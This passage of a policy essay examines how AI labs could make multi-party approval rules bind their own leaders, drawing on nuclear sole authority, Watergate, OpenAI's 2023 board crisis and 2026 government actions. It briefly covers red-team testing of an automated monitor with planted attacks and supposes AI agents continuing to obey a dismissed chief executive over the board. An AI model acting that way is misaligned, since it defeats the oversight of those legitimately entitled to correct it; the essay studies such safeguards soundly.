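A lab's own security team can collect these measures every week, but it can't vouch for the rule to outsiders because it answers to the lab's leadership. A government body, an audit firm or a nonprofit evaluator could, though it would face the same questions as approvers about who pays it and who can dismiss it.

In a two-week pilot with Anthropic, Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic the ones that got past its automatic reviewer. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, Apollo tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Auditors could test human approvers in the same way, keeping some of the planted requests secret from the lab until the test.

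Auditors need machine-generated records of what ran and who read what, the full approval log, and the list of everyone exempt from the rule. They don't need the model weights. They should be able to choose which cases to examine, plant test requests without warning, interview approvers without a manager present, and attempt a forbidden action themselves, such as starting a large run with one signature. NSA officials had reported most of their initiatives complete, but people had to visit the sites and check the racks in person to find out which ones were finished.

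## Making the rule hold against the lab's own leaders

The nuclear two-person rule binds the people who carry out a launch order but not the president who gives it, so copying it would not restrain a lab's chief executive. Labs can learn more from the long American debate over whether anyone should be able to refuse the president's order.

### An order that needs no second approval

The president's power to order a nuclear strike alone, known as sole authority, rests mostly on custom. Knight-Boyle, in *All the King's Weapons*, a study published by the Federation of American Scientists, finds that it was first written down in a 1948 National Security Council policy. Wellerstein dates the practice to August 10, 1945, when President Truman ordered the military to drop no more atomic bombs without his explicit approval. Sole authority therefore began partly as a restraint on generals. It moved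 the decision to an elected official but gave nobody the job of checking that official.

At least two senior officials have tried informally to add a check on a president's power to order a nuclear launch. In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried by President Nixon's behavior, reportedly told military officials to get approval from him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a launch. Near the end of President Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked officers to call him about any such order. Knight-Boyle points out that officers had no duty to follow either instruction, and that Schlesinger and Milley might have been unable to stop an order even if they had heard of it. According to Wellerstein, the defense secretary's role in nuclear use is mainly advisory, and a determined president can easily bypass it.

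A lab's head of security could try the same thing by privately asking staff to check with them before giving the chief executive any model weights. That might work once, but the chief executive could cancel the instruction with one email, and staff who still followed it would then be breaking the rules.

The main check on a president who orders a nuclear launch is the small group of senior officers who would receive the order. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that these officers would ask questions, bring in other officials and refuse an illegal order. Launch crews can't do this, because the order reaches them without explanation and they have to presume it is lawful. An engineer whose manager asks for a copy of a model's weights is in much the same position, so the power to refuse is more useful when held by someone who knows what the copy is for.

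### Proposals for a second approver

Several proposals would give someone else a formal say. A bill that Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced in January 2025 would require Congress to approve a nuclear first strike. A bill that Representative Scott Peters introduced in May 2025 would require the defense secretary to certify to Congress that a first-strike order is valid and legal. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, two national security scholars, proposed that the defense secretary certify the order as valid and the attorney general certify it as legal, except during an enemy attack.

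The best-known objection is that a second approval takes time. President Reagan wrote of having six minutes to decide how to respond to "a blip on a radar scope." A second approver who was dead, unreachable or undecided could leave the country unable to respond, and an enemy who knew this might be less afraid to attack. The objection is strong for retaliation but weak for a strike that the president starts, when no missile is incoming. But with an exception for enemy attacks, someone would have to decide within minutes whether it applied.

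An AI lab has nothing like a six-minute deadline. Its chief executive would more likely argue that a competitor is about to pull ahead, and waiting two days for approvers would delay the lab by at most two days. An exception to the rule would be more dangerous than that delay. At a lab, "except under enemy attack" would become something like "except when a competitor is close behind", and a chief executive could claim that in almost any month.

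Knight-Boyle also argues that a de facto veto over the president probably wouldn't survive a constitutional challenge, but a company doesn't face that problem. The objection that a presidential appointee is unlikely to check the president is much more relevant to a company. Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best option as long as nuclear weapons exist, and doubts that any president would limit their own power. Even if one did, the next administration could easily overturn the limit.

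### Getting around a rule without breaking it

A chief executive can get around an approval rule without breaking it. They can replace an approver, redefine what needs approval, declare an emergency, move the work somewhere the rule doesn't apply, or amend the rule.

President Nixon's administration used the first and last of these in 1973. Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate break-in and its cover-up, had demanded tapes of Nixon's conversations. A Justice Department regulation barred the attorney general from removing Cox except for "extraordinary improprieties." On October 20, Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to fire Cox. Richardson, who had promised the Senate that he would protect the prosecutor's independence, resigned instead. The deputy attorney general, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his job. Robert Bork, the solicitor general,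 then became acting attorney general and fired Cox that evening. Three days later, Bork revoked the regulation.

Two of the three officials refused, but Cox was still fired. Even if each had independently had only a 30% chance of complying, there was a 66% chance that at least one would. The same problem arises when a requester can ask one approver after another, but it was worse here because the requester could also empty the post and promote the next person into it. A lab could close this gap by treating an approver's departure as a refusal of every pending request, so that a successor can't approve them.

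In November a federal judge ruled that the dismissal had been illegal because Bork had fired Cox while the regulation was still in force. The judge called the regulation's later revocation a ruse. By then Leon Jaworski had replaced Cox, who did not return.

Public anger over the dismissals had forced the administration to give Jaworski better protection. Under a new regulation, Nixon could not dismiss Jaworski without first consulting eight congressional leaders from both parties and finding that their consensus supported it. When Jaworski went to court for more tapes, Nixon's lawyers argued that judges had no authority to settle a dispute inside the executive branch. In July 1974 the Supreme Court rejected this argument, partly because the regulation gave Jaworski the power to contest Nixon's claims and bound the executive branch as long as it remained in force. Nixon resigned about two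 weeks later.

Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India involved two of the other methods. In 2022 Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. Late that year, before GPT-4 was public, Microsoft mixed results from an early version into Bing searches for some users in India without the board's review. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, described the episode to the *New York Times* in 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed it and said the board had approved the test afterwards.

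A small test is easy to define as something less than a release. This one also ran at another company, where OpenAI's staff could not see it start, so nobody had to persuade or outvote the safety board. According to Keach Hagey, a journalist who wrote a book about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the independent directors heard about the breach only when an employee stopped one of them after a six-hour board meeting. To prevent this, a lab's rule has to cover every company that holds a working copy of the model, and the partner's machines should block any use for a new purpose without a valid approval.

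Claims of emergency are harder to guard against because some of them are real. In August 2025, President Trump declared a "crime emergency" in Washington and used a 1973 law to take control of the city's police. The city's attorney general sued, arguing that the takeover exceeded the law's limits. The law also capped his control at 30 days unless Congress extended it. Congress didn't, so his control lapsed, although National Guard troops deployed under other powers stayed. A chief executive's emergency powers should likewise expire on a date that only other people can extend and, like any override, should cover only a narrow list of actions.

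Leaders who control the board may be able to amend the rule in a single meeting. A notice period would help, even where amendments need the approvers' consent. For example, an amendment could take effect 60 days after its announcement, with the old rule governing every request made in between.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board had the formal power that most proposals for restraining a lab's leaders try to create. It ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and it could dismiss the chief executive. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman. They said that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave few details.

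Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, said on November 20 that it would hire Altman to lead a new AI group. It also had jobs for OpenAI's staff, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move there unless the board resigned. Many had a financial interest in the outcome, because a pending sale of employee shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. A law firm later concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal.

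The board followed its rules and still lost, because the company could not operate without people who sided with Altman. In practice, those people and Microsoft could block its decision. The directors also had little power except to dismiss the chief executive, a limit that turns any serious disagreement into a fight over who runs the company. Refusing one request is a much smaller step, and staff are less likely to threaten to quit over a delayed training run than over the loss of a leader they like.

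To prepare for the week after a refusal, a future board would need its own lawyers, a public explanation ready to publish, and an agreement with the company's computing suppliers about whose instructions they will follow.

### When leadership no longer needs the staff

The employees' letter in 2023 would have had little influence if AI systems could have done their work. Automation therefore weakens staff who want to protect a chief executive as much as staff who want to restrain one. In principle, this helps a board, which could dismiss a chief executive without the company collapsing over a weekend.

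In practice, whether the rule holds against a lab's leaders depends on whom its AI systems obey. Suppose a board dismisses a chief executive, but thousands of agents take instructions from accounts that the chief executive set up. The agents could keep working for the dismissed executive, and few employees would be left to notice or to switch them off. But if the agents recognize the board's authority and someone other than the chief executive controls the accounts, the board's decision could take effect in minutes.

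Well before any dispute, a lab should state in the document that sets its models' behavior whose instructions count when the board and the chief executive disagree. It should also rehearse the handover of accounts. Forethought also suggests configuring AI systems to alert independent outsiders if anyone asks for help seizing power. Like training models to refuse such requests, this works only if the person under suspicion can't retrain the models first.

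The computing supplier would matter even more than it did in 2023, because it could cut off the lab's only remaining workforce. A lab that owned all of its data centers would have no such supplier, so one fewer outside party could constrain its chief executive.

### Who can undo each kind of protection

Forethought describes a trade-off in which laws are harder to pass than company policies but also harder to remove. Trustees and contracts fall somewhere in between.

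| Protection | Current example | Who can undo it | What they would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Anthropic's 14-day wait | The chief executive | Announce a change, or quietly stop |
| Trustees | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | A large supermajority of shareholders | Win a vote, without needing the trustees' consent |
| Safety committee | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | Risk a challenge from two state attorneys general |
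| Contract | A lab's limits on how a government may use its models | Both parties together, or either one by leaving | Agree to new terms or find another partner |
| Law | Three proposals in Congress, none of them in force | Congress and the president | Pass another law, or stop enforcing this one |

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that, as an experiment, the company would wait two weeks after developing each new frontier model before using it for research that makes AI more capable. This isn't a multi-party rule, since it doesn't require anyone's consent, and Amodei, the person it would most need to restrain, can currently end it. It would be a more useful restraint if named people could extend the wait by objecting during the two weeks.

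The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. They hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove a majority of the company's directors, and they are entitled to advance notice of some major corporate changes. But they don't vote on training runs, access to weights or deployments. To stop one of these, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, which takes time and could set off the kind of fight that OpenAI's board lost. A sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders can also change the arrangement without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic called this a failsafe and had a sensible reason for it, since the company was testing an unfamiliar structure that might work badly. But some shareholders, including some of Anthropic's leaders, have a great deal to gain from a faster release.

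OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power to require safety measures for a model, up to halting its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, it kept the committee under its nonprofit board and included this power in agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. Most of the nonprofit's other directors serve on both. Because the committee's stated power to halt applies to releases, it would be a much weaker check on a model that the company used only internally. The committee's strength comes from the two attorneys general, elected officials whom OpenAI can't dismiss.

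Forethought considers contracts between labs and governments especially promising because each side could veto dangerous projects and neither could change the terms alone. Events in 2026 exposed a weakness in this idea. After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk," the first time a US company had received that designation. On June 5, a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. The government could punish Anthropic and buy from another company without rewriting Anthropic's terms, so a contract protects its terms only while each party needs the other. The two parties can also agree to weaken it, so a contract meant to protect the public should give an outsider, such as a trustee, the right to enforce it.

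A law is the hardest kind of rule for a lab's leaders to undo. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals in Congress as of December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment. The commerce secretary could block a release.
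- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on December 3, according to Targeted News Service.
- The FRONTIER Act, a revised bill from Representative Lori Trahan, has no binding federal safety standards. Like the MONITOR Act, it would rely on independent organizations to check models.

Each of these would add an outside approver or tester rather than require several people inside a lab to agree. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to requiring internal agreement. It would allow the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to make companies maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds. The center could plausibly use the oversight power to require a quorum for particular decisions. It could also set a minimum number of people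 who must understand and approve a training run, however few the lab still needs to carry it out.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, mentions the draft's civil penalties, which would give leaders a reason to comply. So would the draft's plan to make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others.

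The draft's biggest problem is timing, as Hashim and colleagues note. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill on January 1, 2027, those measures would take effect in July 2028. Anthropic thinks its AI could automate or greatly speed up AI research by early 2027, so the human oversight requirement might take effect after the staff it was meant to empower had lost most of their influence. Until then, a lab would have to rely on weaker protections that it can set up now.

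### Whether a removable rule still deters

A determined leader with enough allies can remove most of the protections in the table. Forethought argues that the protections are still worth having because many people who might seize power are opportunists. They would act if they had easy access to a powerful model and no guardrails, but they wouldn't plan for months to get that access. A rule that removes the easy opportunity could therefore stop most attempts.

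The size of this effect depends on how many leaders are opportunists, which nobody has measured. Suppose 5% of lab leaders would misuse a private, guardrail-free model if they could get one by asking an engineer, and four in five of them would give up if they first had to change a rule in front of the board. The risk would then fall from 5% to 1%. If only one in five would give up, it would fall to 4%.

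A single official could revoke either of the two Watergate regulations. The first failed within hours. The second held for the rest of Nixon's presidency, though he had even more reason to want Jaworski gone. The legal form hadn't changed much, but Congress was by then considering impeachment, and Nixon would have had to involve eight congressional leaders before dismissing Jaworski. This suggests that a revocable rule deters when outsiders would know of its removal in advance and could act. Microsoft's test in India met neither condition, and the joint safety board's rule was bypassed without being removed.

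Deterrence probably works less well on a leader who sincerely believes that the rule is harmful. A chief executive who thinks a less careful competitor will win the race could feel obliged to remove the rule, and would say so openly. A lab can also remove a rule for innocent reasons. It might drop a second approval that slows research, and months later a leader might discover that nothing stops them from making a private copy. That is another reason to keep the rule's burden on researchers low.

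Forethought also argues that leaders have a reason to agree to strong rules before anyone knows who will be in a position to abuse them. A chief executive who expects to lead the race has less reason to agree than one who fears abuse by a competitor or a president. This is a reason to adopt rules across the industry while several labs are still close in the race and, if no lab will go first, to make each lab's rule take effect only if the others adopt theirs.

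### When a government holds the veto

Requiring approval from an outside party solves the problem of a chief executive who can dismiss every approver, but that party could misuse its power to refuse. A government is the most obvious candidate and also the most dangerous, because it has many other ways to put pressure on a lab.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to submit models voluntarily for safety testing 30 days before release. It stated that nothing in the relevant section authorized mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models under a different power, export controls. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) gives the sequence:

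| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 12 | The Commerce Department barred people who weren't US nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including foreign employees of US companies |
| June 13 | Anthropic suspended both models for all users |
| June 26 | The government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a selected group of US companies and agencies |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions |
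| July 1 | Fable 5 was available to the public worldwide |

The European Union negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos, then lost it within days of receiving an offer. Chatham House criticizes the reversals as confusing for markets and allies, and notes that blocking a model just before release does not slow its development.

OpenAI was affected too, limiting the launch of GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a wider release in July. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank and frequent critic of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the threat of export controls has made a supposedly voluntary system compulsory. It points out that the government finalized its framework for these reviews in August without publishing it. An administration could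 therefore secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election, or delay one company's release while clearing the release of a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

These are hypothetical abuses, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The model's hacking abilities had also worried people outside the administration. But the government had been fighting Anthropic for months over limits on military use, and outsiders could not tell whether the action was a security decision or a punishment. Someone designing a veto should assume that its holder will sometimes have a motive like this.

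The June restrictions could also have disrupted a lab's internal rule. If two of the five approvers in a 3-of-5 rule were foreign nationals, they would have lost access to the model they were supposed to judge. Without substitutes, all three remaining approvers would have to agree. If each could be reached 90% of the time, the chance of reaching enough approvers would fall from 99% to 73%. A lab should name substitutes of more than one nationality.

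The draft federal law that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 tried to limit abuse by making the government's power hard to use. A judge in Washington could halt a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise the draft. The advocates have a point, because a plan for a training run almost never shows an imminent threat when the model doesn't exist yet. Under such a test, only the lab could refuse a run at this stage, when refusing is cheapest.

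It makes more sense to match the strictness of the test to the kind of act. A government could have broad power to delay a large training run or the export of weights, where a delay does the public little harm, and much narrower power to block a release that competitors and users are waiting for. The Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions if the government disclosed them, companies could challenge them in court, and Congress could override them. A deadline would also help. If the government gave no written reasons within 30 days, the case could go automatically to a judge, so officials couldn't use silence as a refusal that nobody can appeal.

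A lab can also give a government one vote among several instead of a veto, as in a 3-of-5 group that mixes employees with outsiders. This protects the lab from a hostile administration, but three compliant approvers could then outvote a government that was right. For the few acts nobody can reverse, such as publishing the weights of a very capable model, the protection of a veto may be worth the risk of abuse. The lab could then give a veto to each of two public bodies that answer to different people, such as a federal regulator and a state attorney general, with refusals subject to court review.
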